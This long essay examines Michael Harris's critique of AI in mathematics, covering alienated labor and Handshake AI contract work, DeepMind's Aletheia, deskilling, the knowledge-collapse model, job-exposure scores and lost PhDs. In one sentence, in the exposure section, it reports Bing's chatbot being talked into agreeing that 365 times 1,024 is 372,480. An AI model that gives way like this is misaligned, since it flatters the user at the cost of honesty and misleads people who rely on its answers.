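# Michael Harris on automation, deskilling and mathematicians as workers

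## Michael Harris and mathematics as unalienated work

Michael Harris is an American number theorist and a professor of mathematics at Columbia University. Since 2021 he has written a newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*, about what he calls the mechanization of mathematics, meaning the use of machines to check, find or organize proofs. He had already published a book about the profession, *Mathematics without Apologies*, and in June 2026 he helped draft the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics. By August 2026, he reported in *News, rumors, gossip*, graduate students and senior colleagues at a conference in Utah were telling him that they read the newsletter regularly. Harris writes mostly about who builds the machines, who owns what they produce, and what happens to the people who do mathematics now, while much other writing on AI and mathematics is about how good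 the machines are. He set out his argument about work most fully in "Knowledge Collapse", an essay that *Boston Review* published in June 2026. The title phrase comes from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, in which Daron Acemoglu and colleagues model how reliance on AI could erode the knowledge a society holds in common.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols for other specialists and leave out steps those readers can fill in. Formalization means rewriting the proof in a precise language with nothing left out. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof without understanding the subject.

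Harris gives the example of some colleagues who argue that AI will solve mathematics because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, solved Go, and Go and mathematics are both games. Even if mathematics is a game, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument lacks the premise that whatever is true of one game is true of the others.

A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. Mathematicians currently favor Lean, in which a proof is a piece of code. According to Defector's *What Gets Left Out of Math's New Era*, written for lay readers, the proof is correct if the code runs, and if it fails the author tries again. The technique became widely known through Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that the way grocers stack oranges is the tightest possible. The proof relied on more than 100,000 lines of code, and the journal's referees gave up after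 years of trying to verify it. Hales then started a project to formalize the argument, which took eleven years.

That settled whether the proof was correct, but Harris objects that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. He quotes the Russian mathematician Yuri Manin, who said a good proof is one "that makes us wiser". In June Harris described the prospect that many of his colleagues dread, a million-line machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof came in November. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

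### Liking, understanding and giving

Alienated labor is Karl Marx's term, from manuscripts of 1844, for work whose product and process belong to someone else. A weaver in a mill does not own the cloth or decide how to weave it, and works to earn a living. Marx thought such work also cut workers off from one another and from the free, creative activity he took to be distinctively human. Harris counts mathematical research among the few surviving examples of unalienated labor.

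Harris's first premise is that mathematicians choose their work because they enjoy it. The Belgian mathematician Stefaan Vaes said as much to Queen Mathilde when she presented him with a prize. Pierre Deligne, on winning the Abel Prize, recalled discovering that one could earn a living by playing. Remarks by two prizewinners are thin evidence, but the idea also runs through Harris's earlier work. In a January 2021 talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, he asked whether mathematics is a means to an end, which a competent machine might reach just as well, or an end in itself. He borrowed a test from the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who judged carved ornament by whether the carver had been happy making it.

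In *Do Mathematicians Have Responsibilities?*, an essay from early 2017, Harris described a panel on AI whose speakers assumed that people work to "get the job done". On that assumption, anyone is expendable once a machine does the job more cheaply. But if part of the value of mathematics lies in people doing the work and coming to understand something, a cheaper supply of theorems does not make mathematicians redundant.

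Harris's second premise is that understanding is the real product of mathematics, and that proofs, diagrams and definitions are its tokens. He cites the Riemann hypothesis as evidence. Mathematicians looked for a proof for 167 years, long after computers had confirmed the hypothesis to a precision that would satisfy any commercial user, because they wanted to know why the primes behave as they do. Aletheia, a research agent built by Google DeepMind, complicates the contrast Harris draws between such understanding and machine output. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which mathematicians preferred an AI-generated argument to their own and replaced the proofs in their paper with it. People can evidently gain understanding from a machine's proof when it is short enough to read.

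The third premise is that "mathematics only makes sense as a gift economy", in which people freely give results to a community and receive recognition in return. Harris even says that reasons nobody can share do not count as mathematics. This is too strong as a definition. Niccolò Tartaglia kept his method for solving cubic equations secret in the sixteenth century, and it was certainly mathematics. Defector's writer recalls the long age of patronage, when powerful people kept mathematicians for show, and imagines technology companies bringing it back. Open publication looks more like an arrangement that people built and could lose. This weaker claim serves Harris better, because nobody would need to defend sharing if mathematics were shared by definition.

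These premises explain an odd sentence near the end of the *Boston Review* essay. The Leiden Declaration warns that the technology industry threatens the autonomy of mathematics, and Harris tells his readers, "For 'autonomy' read 'unalienated labor'". In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, a column he wrote for Columbia the same month, he used "autonomy" in its more usual sense, for a field that flourishes independently of the commercial AI market. A discipline is autonomous when its members together choose its problems and standards, whereas labor is unalienated when the person doing it controls it. A profession could govern itself very well and still depend on the work of people who have little say, so Harris needs an argument for substituting one term for the other, and he does not give one. His reading also does not bind the other drafters, some of whom collaborate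 with industry laboratories.

### An offer of $185 to $400 an hour

In late January 2026 Harris's department received an email from Handshake AI, the arm of the careers platform Handshake that hires academics to train and evaluate models for AI companies. The email invited senior researchers in fields such as number theory and topology to help train a model to read, interpret and summarize scientific literature. It offered $185 to $400 an hour for about ten hours a week through the end of February, with a likely extension. The engineering school of the University of Southern California (USC) advertised what looks like the same project in *Handshake Opportunity* (2026), at $160 to $185 an hour. In the USC version, professors would judge how well a model summarized their own papers.

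Harris calls the offer "a textbook case of alienated labor". He places it on the same spectrum as microwork, in which people do small online tasks such as tagging images and filtering videos, and notes that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have earned less than $2 an hour. A professor would earn one or two hundred times as much. In Harris's view, the gap in pay doesn't change the worker's relation to the product, because in both cases the firm that commissioned the work owns the result.

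Handshake's rules support Harris on ownership. Handshake states in its FAQ that it and its partner laboratories own any materials created within the program, and that confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming the laboratories, which Harris had only presumed. The evidence on control over the work is more mixed. Contractors set their own hours, may decline projects and keep the rights to their earlier work. But Handshake also warns them in its list of expectations that projects may start, pause or end depending on the laboratories' needs, and that standards may change along the way.

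Harris's test is too broad, because it covers everyone who earns a wage by making things. An engineer at a car company, for example, does not own the gearbox she designs. Marx would have gladly accepted that conclusion, but it means that calling the work alienated cannot show what is wrong with this offer in particular. The term also applies equally to a tenured professor, who can delete the email, and to someone tagging images, who may need the money urgently, though that difference matters to them. Judging a model's summaries is not research, so a number theorist who spent ten hours a week on it could still prove theorems on the old terms for the rest of the week. The email does show that there is a market for mathematicians' judgment, and that what they sell there goes into a product whose maker they cannot name. The sharpest difference from the gift economy is that nobody can cite this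 work or build on it.

### What went into Aletheia

Harris suspects that uncredited labor of this sort also lies behind results that companies present as the unaided work of machines. His example is Aletheia, a system in which one part proposes a solution, a second checks it for errors and a third makes repairs. These steps repeat until the checker approves or the system reaches a preset limit. Aletheia's best-known early result was a paper calculating "eigenweights", constants that appear in a formula of arithmetic geometry. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report that the AI produced all the paper's mathematical content without human intervention.

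Harris answers that commercial secrecy and nondisclosure agreements hide how DeepMind trained the system. He points out that the article introducing Aletheia has 28 authors, only a quarter of them mathematicians, and asks how much of the system's autonomy comes from what Jeff Bezos once called "people-as-a-service". An author list leaves out the uncredited people Harris is worried about, so it cannot settle the question.

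DeepMind has been fairly open about the human work involved in its results. The eigenweights project began with a problem that mathematicians had supplied for an internal benchmark, and humans wrote the final paper, on the principle that only humans can answer for its contents. When the team ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, it returned 212 candidate solutions, which mathematicians then had to evaluate. Of the 200 they could settle, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

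In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, to test AI systems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, say they pasted in the problems word for word and did not intervene; most of the experts they consulted judged that the system had solved six of the ten. Harris writes that DeepMind's entry involved "undisclosed human guidance". This looks like a slip, because Feng, Trinh and colleagues use the same phrase about OpenAI's entry and say that OpenAI admitted it.

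If there is hidden labor in Aletheia, it is most likely in the training. Aletheia grew out of the Deep Think model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) disclosed that this model had access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions, which people wrote and selected.

Tony Feng, a Berkeley mathematician and one of Aletheia's project leads, gave the best-informed reply to Harris. Harris had remarked that mathematicians are deeply involved in training AI systems, as people kept telling him. Feng responded in a private message, which Harris printed in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a newsletter post from the summer of 2026. Feng wrote that people overestimate how much deliberate training matters. He said that most academics who work with AI companies only give feedback or join side projects for fun, and that when he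 had trained models himself, "it did not involve imparting any of my own expertise". He thinks that, to a first approximation, mathematical ability emerges from statistical pattern matching at huge scale.

Feng, unlike Harris, has first-hand experience of a frontier laboratory, but he is describing it under confidentiality, and the company has an interest in using the word "autonomous". On the other side, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, relays reports from practitioners he does not name that published papers and online forums made disappointing training material, so companies had to commission new texts from mathematicians. Handshake's rates show that laboratories expect expert labor to be worth paying for, but not how much of a model's ability comes from it. Feng's account is the more direct evidence so far, but nobody outside the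 companies can check it.

Suppose he is right. Harris can then no longer picture the machine's proofs as secretly relying on the knowledge of hired experts. The Handshake contract is unaffected, since the firm owns the experts' work whether or not it helps the model much. But the question of whose labor the machine uses becomes broader, because the patterns it matches come from papers, textbooks and forum answers that generations of mathematicians gave away. Feng, Trinh and colleagues themselves warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces, without attribution, what it absorbed in training.

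A defender of the companies can reply that a gift comes without conditions. Human readers have always learned from the literature and later sold their skills, without diminishing the literature. DeepMind also published Aletheia's proofs and prompts. Harris's objection is strongest when applied to the model itself, which DeepMind kept. The company contributed theorems to the gift economy but withheld the means of producing them.

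### Salaries, ranks and short contracts

University mathematics is a harder test of Harris's argument because universities pay mathematicians for their work, and Deligne's remark about play also referred to a wage. The wage alone does not undermine the argument, which depends on ownership and control. A tenured professor has considerable ownership and control of her research, since she chooses the problem and publishes under her own name, and the university does not claim the theorem.

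Recognition causes more trouble. The gift economy rewards mathematicians with recognition, which hiring committees and grant panels turn into jobs and money. If mathematicians need to give gifts to stay employed, those gifts are partly investments. As evidence of what his colleagues want, Harris reports that the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that his department sent to the National Science Foundation this year. But these are requests for money, and the word may reflect what panels like to read. Harris is aware of such problems. In the 2021 talk he listed the qualities that mathematicians praise in a proof, such as beauty, insight and influence, and wrote objections beside the list: elitist, self-absorbed, self-perpetuating.

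He also conflates two tests that can give opposite results. Ruskin judged work by whether the worker was happy, and Marx by who owned and directed it. A professor might enjoy spending ten hours a week catching a model's mistakes for Handshake, but the work would still be alienated. A postdoc on a two-year contract might own every theorem she proves and still dread each month because she needs three papers before the next round of applications.

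The word "unalienated" only partly fits people in her position. Doctoral students put their names on their results, which Handshake's contractors cannot do. But many get their problem from a supervisor and support themselves by teaching courses that someone else designed. A temporary lecturer may have no paid time for research and have to do the free, creative part of her job at night. Harris's description best fits tenured professors at research universities, and many other mathematicians hope to reach that condition.

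Harris devoted chapter 4 of *Mathematics without Apologies* partly to the implications of training mathematicians to work for hedge funds, so he has long known that mathematics departments also supply workers to firms that keep their results private. In that chapter and chapter 10, he also attacked the habit of judging mathematics by its usefulness, and he recalls in *Do Mathematicians Have Responsibilities?* that hostile reviewers called him an elitist for it. He answered that "useful" is never a neutral word and that one should ask what the use is. That is a fair reply to a funding agency, but it does less for a doctoral student who wonders why the pleasure of the work should fall mainly to those with secure posts. Harris's best response is the last line of "Knowledge Collapse", where he extends the hope to people who devote their lives "to anything else, because they like it". He wants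 more work of this kind for everyone, and mathematics is his example of it.

Companies in the market he objects to are recruiting students as well as professors. Handshake's *Mathematics PhDs* listing offered $75 an hour. In *Graduate Employer of the Month*, Howard University's graduate school recommends the company to its own students. The work takes six to ten hours a week and pays about $65 to $80 an hour, or about $390 to $800 a week. Harris could treat his email as material for an essay, but a student living on a graduate stipend would find the offer much harder to turn down.

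## How dividing mathematical work could take skill and control from mathematicians

Harris worries about side jobs like the one Handshake offered, but also that research itself could change, with a few people planning a proof while many others, or machines, fill in small pieces of it. Writers on work call the loss of skill that such a change can cause "deskilling."

"Deskilling" has two senses. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman wrote about deskilling by redesign, in which managers break a craft into simple tasks until the job no longer needs the craft. Medical researchers who study AI usually mean deskilling by disuse, in which people stop practicing and do worse without the machine. People who have lost a skill through disuse can practice again, but practice does not help workers whose redesigned jobs no longer need the skill.

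Braverman had worked in manual and office jobs before he became an academic, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *social debraining* (2026). He argued that capitalist technology removes the thinking from most work and concentrates it among a few well-paid professionals. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Cal Newport applies this argument to programmers who now supervise AI agents. He stresses Braverman's link between skill and control, arguing that employees who hand their skilled work to machines become easier to manage.

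"Deskilling" describes Harris's argument, but he does not use the word or cite Braverman in the two essays that bear most directly on the subject, "Knowledge Collapse" and a December 2024 reply to the mathematician Terence Tao. He draws instead on an older episode, from the French Revolution.

### Logarithms made like pins

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. The historian Lorraine Daston describes his pyramid of workers in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. A few distinguished mathematicians at the top chose the general formulas. Below them, seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas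 into numerical steps. At the bottom, seventy or eighty people who knew only elementary arithmetic did millions of additions and subtractions and entered the results in seventeen folio volumes.

Addition was enough because Prony used the method of differences. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the one before. The next gap must be 9, so adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25, without multiplication. Mathematicians can approximate logarithms over short ranges with formulas whose values can be calculated in the same way.

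Harris quotes Prony's observation that the sheets with the fewest mistakes came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". Harris dates the project to the 1820s, a generation too late. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded from the project that if the bottom tier worked mechanically, a machine could replace it. That idea led to his Difference Engine, an ancestor of the computer.

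Babbage also saw that dividing labor can lower costs, because the employer can buy expensive skill only for the hours that need it. Suppose that a proof takes 100 hours and that a mathematician who charges $100 an hour does all of it, for $10,000. If only 10 of those hours need her skill, and someone earning $20 an hour can do the other 90, the bill falls to $1,000 plus $1,800, or $2,800. The employer saves $7,200 without using a machine or getting anyone to work faster, and the mathematician loses nine-tenths of her paid hours. However, somebody also has to divide the work and put the pieces back together. If that person also charges $100 an hour, the split no longer saves money once the coordination takes 72 hours.

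Daston thinks historians should pay most attention to Prony's algebraicists, who did this coordinating. Their kind of managerial skill came to dominate large-scale calculation in observatories, insurance companies and statistical offices. She also finds that reliable calculating machines shifted the tedious work to other people but did not eliminate human calculators, and may even have increased their number.

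One family in her account shows how much reorganizing the work could matter before any machine arrived. William Dunkin, a former miner, calculated tables for the *Nautical Almanac* at his home in Cornwall until 1831, when the almanac's managers moved the work to a London office. For the rest of his life, he regretted losing his home and independence. His son Edwin made a career in the new system, starting at seventeen as a calculator in a supervised room at Greenwich and eventually becoming president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

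Harris refers readers to Matteo Pasquinelli's book *The Eye of the Master*, which he reads as a history of how owners took control of production from the people who operate the machines. In the book's conclusion, *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Pasquinelli (2023) argues that labor has to become mechanical before a machine can replace it, and that the machine's design then copies the way managers had already divided the work. Dividing work this way also ranks people, because it sorts tasks by the skill they need. In an earlier article, *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, Pasquinelli traces the worry about workers losing skill and control to Babbage's contemporary William Thompson, a socialist who argued in 1824 that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had separated it from them.

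Pasquinelli's account of recent AI makes Prony's example a less reliable guide. He calls machine learning "the automation of automation" because a model learns the pattern of a task from data, so nobody has to break the task into steps first. A system that writes an entire proof may make both the algebraicists and the people doing sums unnecessary.

### Tao's project managers

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described his vision of "big math" in a London lecture in July 2024 and in an article for the January 2025 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Large collaborations are common in other sciences, and he expects they may become common in mathematics too. Some contributors would act as "project managers" and write a blueprint, a plan that breaks a proof into small pieces. Others would each formalize a piece in a language such as Lean,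 without needing to understand the whole. Tao said in London that a project manager need not be a technical expert but should be good with people. He said the great promise of such projects was "decoupling" high-level conceptual skill from low-level technical skill.

Harris replied in *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a *Silicon Reckoner* post. He conceded that Tao "makes a pretty good case" but objected that Tao was importing corporate management into mathematics, perhaps along with its values. Tao chose a title from business and software when he could have chosen "orchestra conductor", "choreographer" or "team leader". Harris also complained that Tao wrote about the technology as if it advanced by itself. Tao had compared lay contributors to the amateurs who help astronomers and biologists, and Harris answered with Prony's remark about limited intelligence.

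The complaint about vocabulary is weak. A conductor also tells people what to play, and Harris admits that his own title as leader of a research group in Paris was *chef d'équipe*, or "team boss". The comparison with Prony has more force, because Babbage's principle requires separating conceptual from technical skill. But Prony's calculators were paid employees, whereas a volunteer on an open formalization project can choose a piece, read the whole blueprint and leave at any time. Nobody pockets the $7,200 if the work was already unpaid. Harris's objection would apply fully to a company that hired people to formalize fragments of a proof it owned.

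Tao's best argument is that proof assistants reduce the need for trust. In an ordinary collaboration, every author has to trust everyone else's mathematics, which becomes harder as the group grows. A proof assistant rejects faulty mathematics no matter who wrote it. Alex Kontorovich (2025) calculates in *The Shape of Math To Come* that if each of 1,000 independent steps in a proof has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 0.004% chance of being right. He would rather have ten machine-checked papers a year than a hundred papers a day with one wrong, because he would have to read all hundred to find the wrong one. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already combines the work of hundreds of contributors.

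Tao also hopes that people without advanced training could take part. They may gain skill from the division of labor. An amateur who proves one small lemma in Lean has learned something, and the checker will accept her proof whether or not she has a degree. Harris's quotation from Prony is not evidence against this, because Prony's workers were not trying to become mathematicians.

AI has since become a bigger threat to this hope than the managers Harris had in mind. Small, well-specified lemmas are the easiest part of a blueprint to hand to a machine, and AI systems can now write Lean themselves. Babbage wanted to mechanize Prony's bottom tier first, and Tao hoped to open the corresponding tier of his projects to the public.

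### Who gets credit, and who explains the proof

The moderator in London pointed out that mathematicians' careers do not reward this sort of divided work. Tao replied that funding agencies would have to find new ways to measure contributions. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (Rodrigo Ochigame, 2023) treats this as a central problem. In Ochigame's view, automation usually makes some work obsolete, creates other work, and changes the value of both, rather than just replacing labor.

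Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever first publishes the final steps of a proof. They have no consistent way of rewarding someone who later formalizes it, or who tunes the software and cleans the data behind a discovery. Ochigame warns that mathematicians could end up with hierarchies like those of big physics. In 1988 the planners of a detector at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center drew up rules that made physicists authors of all the physics papers and left engineers off most of them. The need for computing power could create another hierarchy by making researchers depend on rich universities, companies or the military. Ochigame thinks these outcomes are plausible but not inevitable.

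Ochigame also predicts a growing need for people to interpret computer-generated proofs and explain them to others, but could not say whether the profession would value such work. This was speculation in 2023, when Ochigame knew of no important theorem that a largely autonomous search had proved first. There are now several. Explaining a machine's proof takes a great deal of skill and produces the understanding that Harris says mathematicians want. Yet under the present rules, credit goes mainly to the first proof of a theorem. A mathematician who explains a machine's proof therefore keeps her skill but loses much of the recognition for it, a loss that neither sense of deskilling covers.

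Ochigame's examples also suggest how mathematicians could lose skills through disuse. Before Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot could state Peter Scholze's definition of a perfectoid space in Lean, they had to write thousands of lines covering other definitions and theorems. Many researchers say that such work improved their understanding of the mathematics. If a machine does the formalizing, they may get a proof certified as correct without gaining that understanding.

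### A model of knowledge collapse

The most dramatic warning in Harris's *Boston Review* essay comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, which also gave the essay its title. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is common to a community, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms, and in the model it is useless without general knowledge. People who put effort into learning gain both. They benefit from what they learn about their own case, but their small contribution to general knowledge mostly helps others, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make.

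The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X. A person's precision about her own case, Y, is the sum of what she knew already, what her effort adds, and the accuracy of the AI's advice. Her chance of success depends on X and Y together, with diminishing returns to each. More accurate advice raises Y, so further effort gains her less, and she makes less of it. This is a sensible choice for her, but general knowledge depends on everyone's effort:

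1/X (next period) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

Here E is the community's total effort, λ is the amount of shared knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When AI advice improves, E falls and the stock of shared knowledge shrinks.

Whether general knowledge collapses or only shrinks depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. Economists call this sensitivity the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for an extra unit of effort reduces effort by about a third. Below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level but survives. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community's knowledge declines toward zero if it falls below that point. If the AI is also accurate enough to pass a further threshold, the community's knowledge declines to zero wherever it started.

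The threshold of 4 comes from the case where X is very small. Replacing obsolete knowledge then takes effort proportional to X². The reward for learning is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, and people put in too little effort to replace the knowledge that becomes obsolete.

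*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap and that its people all have the same preferences. Mathematicians spend years learning from older ones, and the model omits this kind of transmission. The model's creators accept that institutions matter. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from their research center at MIT, says that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it.

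Harris applies the model to mathematics by saying that the benchmarks for AI mathematics consist of "context-specific problems". He misreads the term. In the model, context-specific knowledge is information about one person's situation that helps nobody else, whereas a theorem is general knowledge, available to everyone. AI adds nothing to general knowledge in the basic model, but real AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians have wanted for decades. The economists also consider AI that generates knowledge without human effort, and find that the stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, though the Stone Center says the stock would still erode unless AI's contribution were very strong. Theorems also do not become obsolete, so Σ² should be zero for mathematics, and then the stock X can never fall, however little effort people make.

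X would suit Harris better if it stood for what living mathematicians understand, which shrinks whenever one of them retires or dies. A library of Lean proofs that nobody has read would then add nothing to X, and maintaining X would depend on people continuing to work through arguments. But Harris also holds that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it. People who enjoy learning are unlikely to cut their effort sharply when its practical reward falls, so their elasticity should be low, and collapse cannot then occur in the model. Harris treats the economists' scenario as remote. He calls it "a more immediately realistic risk" that a flood of plausible AI-written papers will overwhelm peer review.

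### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it, and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined procedures done without AI at four Polish centers, in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

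A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. The experienced doctors' rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell back to 36.3%, which after adjustment was not significantly different from their starting rate. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the results for both groups do not rule out a modest loss. Deskilling by disuse is plausible on this evidence, but nobody has established it, even for a task where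 successes are easy to count.

Harris cites no comparable test on mathematicians, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. Skill at research would be hard to test this way because research doesn't provide a steady supply of similar cases to score. Skill at checking proofs would be easier to test. Researchers could give mathematicians unfamiliar proofs with planted errors, before and after several months of relying on a proof assistant, and count how many errors they caught. This would still test only people who learned to read proofs before machines could do it for them.

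## Graduate students, jobs and the fear of becoming superfluous

Mathematicians could keep all their skills and still lose their jobs if universities stopped paying for what they do. Harris raised that possibility well before machines were proving famous theorems, in a Silicon Reckoner post about the Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machinery in the 1810s. He calls people in that position "superfluous", a term he takes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt.

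### Arendt and the telephone company

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt wrote that totalitarian rule aims at a system in which everyone is superfluous, and she linked that aim to what she called radical evil. Harris borrows only the idea that people can lose their place in society along with their work, while others explain the loss as a law of history. He jokes that Arendt cannot be entirely right, because advertisers still need somebody to target. He also says he is not comparing the mechanization of mathematics to genocide.

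His example is France Télécom, whose workers once had civil service protections, some control over their conditions and pride in a public project. As the state company became the multinational Orange, its managers adopted what Harris calls a "violent" style, and a wave of suicides followed. In 2019 a French court convicted the former president and six other executives of moral harassment. Harris had regularly heard about the new regime from someone who lived through it.

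The case is weak evidence about automation because it concerns managers more than machines. The company wanted to shed staff it could not simply dismiss, so executives pressed them to leave. Harris does not mention that universities face a similar constraint, since tenure also protects people from dismissal. A mathematics department that has to shrink will therefore usually admit fewer students and leave posts unfilled, and nobody counts the people it turns away as laid off.

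Harris complains that his colleagues hardly discuss what will happen to the people technology displaces, including mathematicians. He suspects that few of them have seen it happen to themselves or their families. Walt Hill, who taught Harris algebraic number theory at Princeton and later became a Microsoft executive, was an exception. He and his former Microsoft colleagues used to discuss the problem over lunch. The solution he described to Harris sounded like a universal basic income, but Harris objects that nobody had elected them to solve the problem.

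A basic income would address more of Harris's worry than he acknowledges, though it would protect mathematicians' livelihoods and not their standing. If people do mathematics because they like it, a mathematician who lost her job to automation could carry on with a secure income. But she would still lack students and perhaps readers, and in a gift economy like mathematics, recognition has to come from other people who care about the same questions.

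### What the exposure score measured

In 2023 many mathematicians read that their job was the most exposed to AI. The ranking came from *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They used the US government's lists of the tasks in each occupation and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 each sorted the tasks into three groups: those a model could speed up that much by itself, those that would also need extra software built around the model, and those it could not speed up enough.

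An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. Suppose a model alone could speed up four of a job's ten tasks, and a model with extra software could speed up four more. The job would score 40% on the narrow measure and 80% on the broad one. Mathematicians scored 100% on the narrow measure when GPT-4 rated the tasks, and 100% on the broad measure when people rated them.

The score is easy to misread as a forecast of job losses. If a task takes half the time, an employer can keep half the staff or get twice the work, and the study did not try to say which. Nor did the ratings rest on tests of what models could do. A reader who commented on Silicon Reckoner that September had persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to agree that 365 times 1,024 is 372,480. (It is 373,760.)

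Harris replied to the headlines in a post called "Don't panic over mathematicians' exposure". He pointed readers to a book by the economist Robert Shiller, who studies how stories spread like epidemics and change what people do with their money. One reader thanked him and said the *New York Times* report on mathematicians' exposure had caused "bemusement (certainly not panic)", but that the report might itself become a viral narrative.

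Harris's advice was sound as a reading of the 2023 score. But Shiller's idea is less comforting than it looks, because people can lose their jobs over a false story if those who set budgets believe it.

We can learn little about mathematicians from employment figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only a little over 2,000 people as mathematicians, because it classes professors as teachers. Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says most universities employ so many mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics classes. On that view, a professor's job depends more on enrollment than on who proves the theorems. A university could keep as many people teaching calculus while cutting their paid research time, the part of the job Harris calls unalienated.

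In other occupations, the evidence from 2025 was worst for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the labor market as a whole. The two findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are a small share of the total. If mathematics follows the same pattern, employers will stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss established mathematicians.

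### Two hundred lost doctorates

Harris reported in the Boston Review essay that the United States had lost 200 mathematics PhDs that year. He blamed cuts to graduate programs but did not attribute the cuts to AI. American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, so a loss of 200 would be about a tenth of the total.

He added that the combined market value of the laboratories and startups working on AI mathematics would pay for 200 PhDs a year for the next 500 years. If each PhD costs $400,000, or $80,000 a year for five years, those 100,000 PhDs would cost $40 billion. Whether the comparison holds depends on which companies he includes. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth many times that amount, whereas Harmonic, a startup that Harris mentions, had raised a little over $250 million. The 500-year span also makes the sum sound larger than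 it needs to be, since a fund of about $2.7 billion earning 3% above inflation could pay the annual cost of $80 million forever.

A market valuation is the price of a company's shares, so nobody could spend it on stipends, and the companies did not take the money that graduate programs lost. The comparison shows how differently investors and governments value machine and human mathematics, but not that one is displacing the other.

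AI is also linked more directly to the funding of mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in the summer of 2026, reports that both Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame brought up a recent White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If officials act on that argument, students will lose their places because of AI, whether or not it can do the work they would have done.

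### Finishing other people's projects

Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal largely for proving which arrangement of spheres is densest in eight dimensions. A team that included students was formalizing her proof in Lean when the company MathInc used its AI system to complete the formalization first. The *New York Times* reported this in June 2026 under the headline "They Spent Years on a Math Problem. Then They Were Scooped by A.I."

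Harris called the episode an "act of piracy" in a July Silicon Reckoner post. Jeremy Avigad, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on formalization himself, confronted MathInc's Jesse Han at a meeting held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He told Han that the company's behavior "wasn't good for anybody". Han told the *Times* that the hostile response had only made him more determined to "formalize all of mathematics".

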